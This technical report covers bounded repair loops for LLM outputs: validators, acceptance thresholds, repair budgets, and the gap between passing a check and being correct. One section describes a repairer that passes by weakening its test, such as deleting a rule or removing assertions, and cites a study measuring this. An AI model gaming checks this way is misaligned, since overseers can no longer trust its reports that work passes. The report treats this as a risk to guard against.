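# Bounded repair loops in LLM agent pipelines: repair limits, acceptance thresholds and the final validity test

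## What a repair loop does

A repair loop is software that checks the output of a large language model (LLM), sends faulty output back to a model with the reasons it failed, and checks the corrected version. The loop is bounded if it ends when a version passes or when it has used up a fixed number of corrections. Developers use repair loops when another program will read the output, because that program may stop or run incorrectly if the output has the wrong form. The output may be a database record, a workflow, a computer program or a test question for other models.

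### Why a first attempt may fail

A structured output is text that a program can read without interpretation. It is usually written in JSON, a notation for data as named fields with values, such as `"quantity": 12`. A schema lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each may hold. The developer gives the model a source text and a schema and asks for a record that fits the schema.

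The model generates this record token by token, like any other text, and ordinary generation does not force the result to fit the schema. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a system for running long-lived LLM agents, lists missing commas, unescaped quotation marks, truncated records and invented field names as common JSON errors. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, sorted the failures of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models by cause. The most common cause was that the model wrapped its JSON in a markdown fence (the backticks that mark a block of code), which a program expecting bare JSON could not read. Other outputs exceeded a length limit or returned the schema instead of the data.

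Some failures are due as much to the schema as to the model. One of Verma's schemas required every identifier to begin with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but breaks the rule. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task did not indicate that this form was expected.

Constrained decoding blocks ill-formed text as the model generates it. This prevents many of these faults but cannot enforce every rule a developer may need, so pipelines still check the record afterwards.

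### Generate, validate, repair, stop

A *candidate* is one version of the output, either the first generation or a repaired version. A *validator* checks candidates and may be a schema checker, a hand-written rule, a test run, or a second model acting as judge. The *acceptance threshold* is the score or condition a candidate must meet. A *repair round* is one attempt to fix a rejected candidate, followed by a new check; the first generation counts as round 0. The *repair budget* is the maximum number of repair rounds the developer allows for one output.

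```
 1  function run(request, budget):
 2      candidate = generate(request)              # round 0
 3      round = 0
 4      loop:
 5          errors = validate(candidate)
 6          if errors is empty:
 7              return "accepted", candidate       # exit 1: acceptance
 8          if round == budget:
 9              return "exhausted", candidate      # exit 2: budget spent
10          candidate, round = repair(request, candidate, errors), round + 1
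```

Line 6 sets the acceptance threshold, which here requires that the validator find no errors. With a judge that gives scores, the line might be "if score is at least 0.8". Line 10 passes the original request, the rejected candidate and the error messages to the repairer, which is often the same model that wrote the first version. With a budget of three repairs, a single request can require one generation, three repairs and four validations.

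A request that exits the loop at line 9 is an *exhausted case*. The loop does not specify how to handle such a case, so a developer may discard the last candidate, pass it on with a warning or hand the request to a person. This choice affects any success rate calculated later.

One round is often too few because an error message may not report every fault. In Verma's data, about half of the fenced records also broke a schema rule, usually a length limit. The first error message reported only the unreadable JSON, so the model could not receive the schema error until the next round.

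### Two order records

Suppose a wholesaler of office equipment receives 1,000 orders by email and wants each one as a JSON record. The schema has five required fields: customer, product, quantity, order date (the day the email arrived) and delivery date. The validator checks that no field is missing, that the quantity is a whole number, that both date fields contain dates, and that the delivery date is not before the order date. JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON records, has no way to compare two fields like this, as Verma points out, so the developer writes the last check as ordinary code. The loop allows at most three repair rounds.

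On 28 September 2026 a firm in Leeds asks for twelve DL-40 desk lamps by 05/10/2026. The firm writes the day first. The model reads the month first and returns this:

```
{
  "customer": "Harlow & Finch, Leeds",
  "product": "DL-40",
  "quantity": 12,
  "order_date": "2026-09-28",
  "delivery_date": "2026-05-10"
}
```

The fields and types are valid, but the delivery date falls in May, before the order. The validator rejects the candidate with the message that `delivery_date` is earlier than `order_date`. In round 1, the repairer uses that message to reread the email and changes the date to 2026-10-05, and the record passes. The message identifies the broken rule, but only the email contains the correct date. The record would also have passed if the repairer had changed the delivery date to 29 September, which is incorrect.

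A clinic in York then orders eight lamps for delivery by 12 October, asking for the DL-60 instead of the DL-40 it bought last year. The model returns a record with the right customer, quantity and dates, but with `"product": "DL-40"`. Every field is present, every type is correct, and the delivery date is after the order date, so the validator accepts the record in round 0 and the warehouse packs the wrong lamps.

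### True validity and the validator's verdict

An output has *true validity* if it does what the request asked, whether or not the validator accepts it. For an order record, this means every field agrees with the email. Pipelines rely on validators because checking true validity requires someone to read the email.

The York record is a *false acceptance* because the validator accepted an invalid candidate. The opposite mistake is a *false rejection*. If the firm in the Leeds order had collected the lamps on 21 September and sent its written order a week later, the correct record would have a delivery date before the order date, and the validator would reject it.

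| Candidate | True validity | Validator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, round 0 (delivery in May) | invalid | rejects | correct rejection |
| Leeds, round 1 (delivery on 5 October) | valid | accepts | correct acceptance |
| York, round 0 (wrong lamp) | invalid | accepts | false acceptance |
| Leeds, with the order written after collection | valid | rejects | false rejection |

The *false acceptance rate*, ρ0, is the probability that the validator accepts a candidate, given that the candidate is invalid. The *false rejection rate*, ρ1, is the probability that it rejects a candidate, given that the candidate is valid. Some writers call a false rejection a "false positive", because the validator has reported an error where there is none.

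The *fix rate*, α, is the probability that one repair makes an invalid candidate valid, as happened with the Leeds order. The *damage rate*, β, is the probability that one repair makes a valid candidate invalid. The ten-line loop above never sends an accepted candidate to the repairer, so damage can only follow a false rejection. With the late-written Leeds order, for example, the error message would lead the repairer to replace a correct date with a wrong one.

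Benchmarks suggest that records like the York one are common. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested models on turning 995 synthetic emails into JSON. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, returned 473 readable records with at least one error. None lacked a required field name, but 96% contained a wrong value. When the API also enforced the schema, the number of faulty records rose to 555. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.3% of GPT-5.4's responses fitted the schema, but only 46.9% fully matched the reference answer, both as weighted averages. In *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from PDFs, models reached 90% valid output on one group of documents but a pass rate of only 12.5%.

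These gaps somewhat overstate the practical harm. Singh and colleagues count "United States" as an error where the reference has "American", and Tenckhoff and colleagues count a reworded description as a wrong value. All three benchmarks also predate the models of late 2026. But a record with the wrong product is an error even under generous grading, and a schema check cannot detect it.

### Stopping test, final test, withheld test

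The *stopping test* ends the repair loop when an output passes it. For the orders, it checks fields, types and dates. The *final test* produces the result that the developer reports as the pipeline's validity. The two tests can be different, but developers often use the same test for both, which can inflate the reported figure.

A *withheld test* is one whose content and results never reach the generator or the repairer. The wholesaler could have a clerk read 100 of the emails, write down the product each customer wanted, and compare the list with the finished records. If the York email were in the sample, the comparison would reveal the wrong lamp. The test would no longer be withheld once the developer gave its failures to the repairer for another repair.

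The *reported validity rate* is the share of requests, or of outputs, that pass the final test, so its meaning depends on the denominator. *First-pass validity* is the share of requests whose first candidate passes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 first candidates pass the wholesaler's check, and repair brings the number of accepted records to 950, with the other 50 cases exhausted. First-pass validity is 80%, and the rate after repair is 95% of requests or 100% of accepted outputs. The York record counts as a success in all three figures.

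### Where the pattern came from

Repair loops predate LLMs. In 2009, *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, described a way to repair faulty C programs by generating variants and running each against a set of test cases. Each search stopped at the first variant that passed every test, or after ten generations. Software engineers call this approach generate-and-validate program repair. The paper also reports a false acceptance, in a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. When the researchers left the POST test out of the set, the search closed the hole by disabling POST requests.

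*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) introduced that field's terms for the distinction: a patch is "plausible" if it passes the test suite and "correct" if it removes the defect. GenProg, the system that grew out of the 2009 work, had reportedly repaired 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. Part of the difference came from acceptance scripts that checked whether the program exited without an error code but not what it printed.

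*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applied the repair loop to LLMs by having a single model write an output, criticise it and revise it, for at most four rounds. Scores rose on six of the seven tasks. On mathematics they changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the model, acting as its own validator, seldom detected its mistakes and so had little to repair. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain grew to more than 5% when an external source indicated whether the model's answer was wrong.

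### A current example

OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026) is a guide to building a loop in which Codex, the company's coding agent, updates stale documentation notebooks, which mix explanation with runnable code. Codex first reviews a notebook and lists its problems, then edits a copy. To validate the copy, the program runs it from start to finish, and a model acting as judge checks whether it avoids outdated programming interfaces, whether a reader could run it from a fresh environment, and whether it still teaches what the original taught. Any failures go into the next repair prompt.

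The guide gives four reasons to stop: validation passes, the attempts run out, the list of remaining problems stops changing, or a person needs to make the next decision. Its sample function, `repair_until_done`, implements the first two, with a default limit of three passes. Unlike the ten-line loop, it includes all the notebooks in each pass until validation has accepted them all. Codex therefore keeps editing notebooks that validation has already accepted, and could damage them even if validation never wrongly rejected them.

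In the guide's demonstration, three notebooks pass after one, two and three repair rounds respectively. Each sample file has a preset target round, and a function called `staged_delta` blocks a pass before that round, so these results don't show how fast repair converges.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a similar feature of its agent platform, names the two exits `satisfied` and `max_iterations_reached`. A separate grader compares the work with a written rubric and returns its feedback to the agent. The default limit is again three iterations, and a developer can raise it to 20.

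OpenAI's guide ends with a summary table showing which notebooks passed in each round. The code fills that table from the same validation result that decides whether the loop may stop, so one test serves as both the stopping test and the final test. The workflow also has no withheld test, because the repairer receives the judge's feedback after every failed round.

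## Setting the acceptance test and fixing its thresholds

The wholesaler's validator accepted the York record with the wrong lamp because it did not compare the record with the email. The errors an acceptance test can catch depend on the information it uses. Developers can build a test from up to five layers: parsing, a schema check, rules that span several fields, execution, and a score from a model acting as judge. The early layers need little compute and information, so it makes sense to run them first.

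### Parsing and schema

Parsing checks whether a program can read the candidate as JSON. It catches missing commas, markdown fences and records that break off halfway, but an empty record, `{}`, parses without error. Most models now rarely fail this check. Singh and colleagues found that 19 of 21 models produced unreadable JSON for less than 2% of the 5,000 text records in their benchmark. The worst, the small open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, did so for 13.2%.

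The schema check catches a missing field or a quantity of `"twelve"`, but it accepts any value of the right type, even if it is wrong. In the same benchmark, a model returned "25 to 35" as the age range of a product's target market when the meeting transcript said 15 to 35.

A stricter schema helps a little. If the schema permits only the wholesaler's product codes, the check will reject an invented DL-45, but it will still accept a DL-40 that the customer did not order. A schema that is too strict can also reject correct records, for example when a length cap is set too low.

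### Why constrained decoding guarantees form but not meaning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema, so the model picks from the rest. After `"quantity":`, the decoder blocks a quotation mark and allows digits. It allows both 12 and 21, because both are whole numbers and the schema contains nothing about this order.

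Google, in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025), promised responses that "guarantee adherence to a specific schema", which covers the form of the output but not the accuracy of its values. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for training models on schema-constrained output, a teacher model wrote draft answers that all fitted their schemas by construction. When annotators checked 100 drafts, they edited 77 and changed 272 of 858 values (31.7%).

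Singh and colleagues tested schema enforcement on 115 meeting transcripts, running three models with and without it. Without enforcement, 18% to 24% of values were correct, and enforcement changed that share by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. With enforcement, the share of GPT-5.4's records that fitted the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The paper does not explain the drop, though a record cut off at the output limit would fail in this way. Parsing and schema checks take almost no compute, so a developer who uses constrained decoding should still run them.

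### Rules across fields

*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains that most of its keywords are context-free, meaning that a program can check a value without looking up data elsewhere in the same record. This keeps validation fast and is why the wholesaler's date rule has to be ordinary code. The json-everything project documents an extension that lets a schema take a limit from another field.

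Rules that compare fields catch contradictions within a record, but the York record has none. Catching its error requires a check against the email, which no schema keyword may use. An earlier version of the draft, the IETF's *JSON Schema* (2026) from May, forbids a keyword from basing acceptance or rejection on anything besides the schema and the input being validated. The wholesaler could write its own rule requiring the product code to appear in the email, which would catch many invented codes. The York record would still pass, because the clinic's email mentions both the DL-60 it wants and the DL-40 it bought last year. The rule would also reject a correct record whenever a customer wrote "the same lamps as last time" instead of a code. Most added rules cause some false rejections like this.

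### Execution

If the output is a program or a workflow, the developer can run it. In *Scaffold, Fill, Verify*, Chaves, Novais and Calvache (2026) describe an error that only execution caught. They work at Digibee, whose customers connect business systems through pipelines written in a JSON-based language. One pipeline contained a numeric error code written as a decimal. The validator accepted it, but the engine that runs the pipelines rejected it when that step executed. A test run that took another path would have missed the error. For an order record, the nearest equivalent is a trial import into the warehouse system, which would reveal that a customer has no account and would accept the York order.

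A test run can also fail or pass for reasons unrelated to the fault. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AppEval*, a benchmark in which LLM agents repair mobile apps, guard against this with a two-state acceptance rule. Each task has a defective version of an app, a reference fix and one target test. Xie and colleagues admit the task to the benchmark only if both of these hold:

- On the defective version, the app builds, installs and launches, and the target test runs and ends in an assertion failure. That means the test compared the app's behaviour with the expected behaviour and found a difference.
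- On the fixed version, the same test runs under the same conditions and passes.

A build error, an offline device, a timeout or a crash before the assertion does not count as the required failure. Neither a skipped test nor a run that selected no tests counts as a pass. Otherwise, a command that ran no tests would look like a successful repair because it reported no failures.

The benchmark's audited Android part has 200 tasks that meet the rule, and five agents solved between 22.0% and 90.5% of them. Each task has a single target test, so a pass does not prove that the rest of the app works, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

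The wholesaler can apply the same rule to its validator before the run. The validator rejects the Leeds record with the May date and accepts the one with the October date, so it can detect that error. It accepts both the York record with the DL-40 and a corrected copy with the DL-60, so it cannot detect that one. A few such pairs for each kind of error would show the developer which errors the validator misses.

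### A model judge's score

A model acting as judge can read the email alongside the record, so it could detect the wrong lamp. But it usually returns a score, and the developer has to choose the passing score.

Lyu and Thompson (2026) show in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* that a score means little on its own. They compared ratings from 33 LLM judge configurations with human ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in the relevant occupation rated 61.1% of the responses at 7 or higher on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The share that the judges rated 7 or higher ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B on the same responses.

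Judges that rank outputs about equally well can score them differently, so choosing a judge by its ranking, as developers often do, does not solve this problem. Opus and one fine-tuned judge agreed with the workers' ordering of response pairs almost equally often (59.5% and 59.6%, counting ties as half), but their mean scores were 4.4 points apart, and the fine-tuned judge accepted about 90% of the responses. Matching the workers' mean score is not enough either. GPT-OSS-120B's mean was only 0.12 points above theirs, but its scores bunched near the threshold and it accepted 78.4% of the responses.

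### Choosing the threshold from labelled examples

The developer therefore has to set the threshold for a particular judge, with a particular prompt, on examples whose true validity is known. Suppose the wholesaler adds a judge that scores each record from 0 to 1. A clerk reads the emails behind 200 records that passed the earlier layers and finds 160 valid and 40 invalid. The developer then compares three thresholds:

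| Threshold | Valid records rejected (ρ1) | Invalid records accepted (ρ0) | Invalid share of accepted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 of 160 (2.5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 176 (11.4%) |
| 0.8 | 16 of 160 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 152 (5.3%) |
| 0.9 | 48 of 160 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 114 (1.8%) |

Raising the threshold lowers false acceptance and raises false rejection. Only a better judge, or better evidence for the judge, would lower both. After a false acceptance, the loop stops and the wrong lamps are shipped. After a false rejection, the loop runs an unnecessary repair, which may damage a correct record. A wrong delivery costs far more than a model call, which favours a threshold of 0.9, but at that threshold the loop would send 30% of its correct records for repair.

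Small counts give imprecise error rates. Two false acceptances among 40 invalid records is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 17%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty when setting the threshold. The developer chooses the highest tolerable error rate and a confidence level, and the method uses labelled examples to find a threshold for the judge's uncertainty that meets both. When the judge is too uncertain, the method searches the web for evidence, and if that does not help, the case goes to a person. The error limit covers both false acceptances and false rejections among the verdicts the judge gives. A wholesaler concerned mainly with wrong deliveries would need to limit the error rate among accepted records instead.

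The labelled sample may also have a different mix of scores from the full batch. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) deals with this in a system where a proxy scorer accepts the clear cases and passes the others to a more expensive model. For each of about 200 possible thresholds, the method:

1. divides the labelled cases that the threshold would accept into score ranges;
2. estimates the error rate in each range;
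3. counts the unlabelled cases in the same range and projects the error rates onto them.

It then picks the threshold that needs the fewest calls to the expensive model while still meeting the accuracy target.

A threshold set on first generations has no guarantee for repaired records in round 2. *SCOPE* (2026), which calibrates judges that compare two answers, guarantees its error limit only if the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix. Repaired records may not meet this condition, because the repairer has rewritten them in response to the judge's objections and the judge may miss their remaining errors more often. The clerk should therefore label some repaired records as well.

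The developer also has to calibrate the probability of acceptance rather than the mean rating. Lyu and Thompson first adjusted each judge's scores to predict the workers' mean rating and then applied the threshold of 7, but the median error in the acceptance share was still 10.7 percentage points. When they estimated the probability of acceptance directly, the error fell to at most 0.1 points. However, a constant fitted to the labels, with no judge, did about as well. A correct overall share is therefore weak evidence that a judge accepts the right records, so the developer still needs ρ0 and ρ1.

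These two rates also matter when the developer sets a pass mark for a whole batch. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small labelled set and shifts the pass mark to allow for them. In this report's notation, if a share *q* of records is truly invalid, the judge should reject a share of

ρ1 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) × *q*.

Suppose the wholesaler can tolerate 5% invalid records and uses the threshold of 0.8. If exactly 5% of a batch is invalid, the judge can be expected to reject 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 13.5% of the records. A rule that allows the judge to reject at most 5% would therefore fail batches that are good enough.

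### Why the threshold has to stay fixed

Suppose the developer starts the run at 0.8, sees many rejections, and lowers the threshold to 0.6 for round 1. On the 200 labelled records, the pass rate rises from 76% to 88% even if the repairer changes nothing. Of the 24 newly accepted records, 12 are invalid. A chart of pass rates by round would show a 12-point gain that appears to come from repair. Raising the threshold between rounds could hide a real gain.

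Changing the judge's model, prompt or rubric has a similar effect, because it can shift every score while the threshold stays at 0.8. Chaves and colleagues changed their judge's input between two rounds of experiments, so they compare its scores only within each round.

Fixing the threshold before the run also stops the developer from trying several and reporting the one with the best results. Some pipelines already re-apply the same gates after every repair. If the threshold is badly wrong, the developer can choose a new one and rescore the saved candidates from every round. The rates are then comparable, but the old threshold still determined when the loop stopped or made a repair.

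### Keeping the test out of the repairer's reach

A repairer with write access to the test can pass by weakening it. In the order pipeline, the repairer could delete the date rule and leave the May delivery date unchanged.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs*, studied a task in which the repairer has to edit the tests. They collected 500 cases from open-source Java projects in which a change to the program had broken an existing test. An LLM had to update the test so that it passed again and still checked what it was meant to check. A model could also make the test pass by removing its assertions, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare each repair with the developers' own update and flag weakened tests.

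To check this judge, one author inspected a random sample of the 92,054 repairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The paper gives the sample size as 383 but reports that author and judge agreed on 375 of 382 repairs, and that 7 of 375 (1.87%) were weakened. Seven is also the number of disagreements (382 minus 375), so the two figures may have been mixed up.

Even if 1.87% is right, the share of accepted tests that were weakened may be higher, because the researchers appear to have sampled from all repairs, including those that failed, and a weakened test is more likely to pass. They also acknowledge that the judge detects only crude weakening, such as a removed assertion. The result suggests that blatant weakening was uncommon in this setting, but it gives no reliable rate for subtler cases.

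File permissions are a simpler protection when the agent's output is not the test. In AppEval, the reference fix may change only production files, the test patch may change only test files and their registration, and the agents never receive the hidden test. A developer can similarly keep the schema, rules and threshold where the repairer cannot change them, and load a clean copy before each check.

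### When the validator rejects correct work: the Digibee study

A fixed and protected test can still be wrong, and the Digibee study shows how this affects both repair and measurement. Chaves and colleagues compared two LLM systems that build integration pipelines from a written specification. The baseline is the company's existing builder, in which an agent writes the whole pipeline and then repairs it until it passes the validator and a test run or reaches a limit. In the new "scaffolded" builder, a strong model plans the structure, a smaller model fills in each step, and the loop then sends each error back to the step that caused it.

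The new builder sorts every validator message into one of four classes before it repairs anything:

| Class | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The validator, or a service behind it, failed | Retry the call |
| False positive | The pipeline is valid and the error is spurious | Leave the pipeline alone |
| Provisioning | The test environment lacks something, such as a connector | Do not count it against the builder |
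| Genuine | Any other error | Repair the step |

A "false positive" here is a false rejection. In one common case, the validator rejected a correct reference to a platform-wide variable because it had no record of the variable. During development, Chaves and colleagues found that making repairs in response to every message damaged correct steps, but they do not say how often this happened.

The new builder applies each change by a model to a copy of the last accepted pipeline and compares the two versions on genuine validation errors, structural defects, data-flow problems and the test result. It keeps the change only if none of these gets worse and no new error appears on a step that the change touched or that previously had no errors. A correction must also reduce the number of errors or failing steps. If a repair after a failed test run does not lead to a pass, the builder restores the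 earlier version.

In late October 2026 the team ran both builders on 35 customer cases it had used during development. In mid-November it ran newer versions on 32 cases held out from the development of both builders. The table gives the difference in pass rate in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive figure favours the new builder.

| Acceptance test | October, development cases | November, held-out cases |
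|---|---|---|
| Each builder's own report of validity | +17.6 (4.5 to 31.4) | not reported |
| Common triage of messages, plus execution | +11.9 (1.0 to 24.0) | −1.6 (−4.7 to 0.0) |
| Raw validity, plus execution | +4.3 (−8.6 to 17.9) | −9.4 (−18.8 to −1.6) |
| The new builder's test harness for both | not reported | +10.9 (2.3 to 20.3) |

The builders' own reports favoured the new builder, because only it discounted spurious messages. When the team applied the same four triage classes to both builders, seven of the baseline's pipelines turned out to be valid. The baseline had classed them as invalid and never tested them. The team ran all seven and five passed, which narrowed the gap between the builders from 17.6 points to 11.9.

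Raw validity counts every validator message as an error, including spurious ones. This lowers the new builder's pass rate more than the baseline's, because the new builder leaves pipelines with spurious messages unchanged, while the baseline keeps rewriting until the messages stop. On the larger set of October cases, the new builder passed 98.4% with triage and 81.0% without it, compared with 78.6% and 73.8% for the baseline. Over all 35 cases, the gap between the two without triage was 4.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

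The new builder's October advantage did not reappear in November. With common triage, the baseline passed every held-out case and the new builder passed nearly every one. Without triage, the baseline was clearly ahead. The difference between the results with and without triage came entirely from one kind of spurious message, which affected 12 pipelines from three cases. The new builder had produced 11 of them, and all 12 ran in the engine. When the team ran both builders' pipelines through the new builder's own test harness, the new builder led by 10.9 points. Part of this lead came from failures where there was too little test data for some of the baseline's business checks. Excluding those failures reduced the lead to 4.7 points, with an interval that includes zero.

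The baseline had also changed in the meantime, because its developers had allowed it more correction cycles. Its pass rate on the larger development set rose from 78.6% to 96.8%, but the test environment had changed too, so the study cannot separate the two causes. The new builder's cost advantage held up better, at 49.3% per case in October and 74.2% in November on the development cases.

The October acceptance result deserves less weight than the interval of 1.0 to 24.0 suggests. The team settled on common triage only after the October runs, and the same people built both builders, help maintain the validator and decided which messages were spurious. They disclose this, and they do not report a difference in acceptance on the held-out cases because its direction depended on the test. They recommend deciding acceptance by execution and applying the same triage to every system in a comparison.

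## How many repair rounds to allow

Once the acceptance test is fixed, the developer has to set a repair limit, the maximum number of repair rounds for one output before trying something else. Extra rounds give a rejected output more chances to pass, but each one adds a model call and a check, makes the user wait longer, and may not help.

### What a budget prevents

Without a limit on retries, a repair loop may never end. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 open-source agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects, and 17 of the 68 were retry loops. In LiteRAG, for example, a planner calls a model repeatedly until the reply parses as a plan. The code ignores parsing errors and has no retry limit or timeout, so the calls continue and their cost grows for as long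 as the model returns malformed plans.

The major agent frameworks offer an iteration limit, but developers may leave it out or apply it to the wrong loop. For example, a limit on the steps within one repair does not limit the number of repairs.

A very high repair limit is not much better than no limit. *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, 2026) used LLMs to turn life-insurance contracts into ontologies, which are formal models of concepts and their relations, and capped repair at 1,000 cycles. Most successful runs needed no repair, but other successful runs took up to about 50 slow, expensive cycles to fix a minor syntax error. The failed runs never recovered, and the researchers stopped them by hand. In those runs, the model kept rereading the lines around the reported error when the missing full stop was dozens of lines earlier,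 or it added commas and semicolons until the file filled with junk. The model had about 30 billion parameters, and a stronger one might get stuck less often.

A loop can also oscillate when repairing one fault introduces another. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) describes a programming problem on which Llama 4 Maverick returned a wrong result, then used an undefined name, then returned two more wrong results, and finally timed out.

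### Choosing the budget from a trial run

To choose a budget, the developer needs to know how many outputs each round adds. Suppose the wholesaler runs a trial on 1,000 orders with a budget of five. The validator accepts 800 records in round 0, and repair then goes as follows:

| Round | Records sent for repair | Newly accepted | Repairs per newly accepted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 1.8 |
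| 2 | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 48 | 1 | 48 |

If one repair and its check cost 2 cents, an extra accepted record costs 12 cents in round 3 and 50 cents in round 4. If a clerk can enter a failed order by hand for 40 cents, the wholesaler should stop after round 3. The trial has to run past the likely limit on rounds so the developer can see where the gains from further rounds level off.

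This calculation assumes that every accepted record is correct. The case for late rounds is weaker if some accepted records are wrong or if repairs cause damage. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) found such damage to be common under stress.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, replace the table with a formula. They assume that the effectiveness of debugging falls exponentially:

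E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the share of problems that the first generation solves, t is the number of debugging attempts, and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness has fallen by θ percent after

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

attempts, rounded up. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a λ of 0.768. An 80% loss therefore takes ln(5) / 0.768 = 2.1 attempts, which gives a budget of three. Most of the 18 models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

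The developer still has to choose θ for the formula, and a cost comparison like the wholesaler's is one way to do that. The curve also fitted three of the models poorly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the problems in too few rounds to fit a curve at all. Current models would probably do the same on problems this easy, so a table of counts is the safer guide.

### The Humboldt and Korea University study

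Adnan and Kuhn list code-generation tools that allowed 5, 10 and 25 attempts, usually without a stated reason. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether three is enough. They ran four existing tools and a simple baseline that imitates a person pasting errors back into a chat. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. They ran each tool with three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini) and allowed up to ten repairs.

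The table shows the percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step, averaged over the three models. For example, a rise from 10% to 30% of tasks completed is a 200% increase.

| Tool | Task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat baseline | Test generation | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| INTERVENOR | Code generation | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
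| CASCADE | Test generation | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LDB | Code translation | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | Code generation | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | Code generation | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain, and that improvement is close to zero soon after steps 5 to 7. This holds better for OpenCodeInterpreter with tests in the first prompt, where compounding the average improvements for steps 4 to 10 gives a further gain of about 0.5%, than for the chat baseline, where it gives roughly 26%. With a limit of three repairs, the chat baseline would have missed about a fifth of the tasks it eventually completed.

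The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. With LDB, Qwen completed about 30% of tasks before any repair and Gemma about 85%, but both curves flattened at about the same step. The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter suggest why. Without tests in the first prompt, the model has no information about what the code must do until the first failure report, so the first "repair" is closer to a first informed attempt.

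Completion in this study means passing automated checks, such as compilation and test runs, which may accept faulty code. All three models are low-cost, and stronger models may need fewer repairs. The researchers did not repeat the runs for every configuration, so a difference of a few tenths of a percent between late steps could be noise.

The number of rounds also depends on the size of the job. *Library-Aware Doubles and Iterative Repair for Large Language Model-Generated Unit Tests* (2026) reports a median of 2 or 3 iterations for small and medium firmware builds. For large builds, the median was between 4 and 9.5, depending on the configuration. A pipeline that handles all sizes may need one repair limit for small and medium jobs and another for large ones.

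### Which errors resist repair

Arimbur's study gives counts for each round. Seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and four versions of Llama, attempted the 164 HumanEval problems and 257 problems from MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Each model had one first attempt and up to four repairs. Repair raised the pass rate of every model, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. Added up over the seven models, the HumanEval counts are:

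| Repair round | Failing before the round | Newly solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

After four repairs, 110 of the 229 failures remained. The share solved falls from round to round partly because the easy failures are solved first, so the decline does not prove that the model is getting worse at repair.

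Repair rates varied widely by type of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, where the code refers to something undefined, and about 66% of syntax errors. They repaired only about 45% of assertion errors, where the code runs but returns the wrong result. A name error message includes the undefined name, but an assertion error gives little information about why the result is wrong. On the shorter MBPP problems, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

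Some of the gain came from fixing badly formatted output. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest HumanEval gain, but it started low partly because its reasoning text sometimes got mixed up with the code that the test program extracted. Gains from fixing that problem are little evidence of how well a model corrects its logic.

These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, and both benchmarks are old, public and easy, so the percentages don't predict well how a current pipeline will perform. The ordering of error types probably carries over better, because it depends on how much information each error message gives. In the order pipeline, a missing field should take one round to fix, while a date that breaks the date rule may take several.

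### What the error message contains

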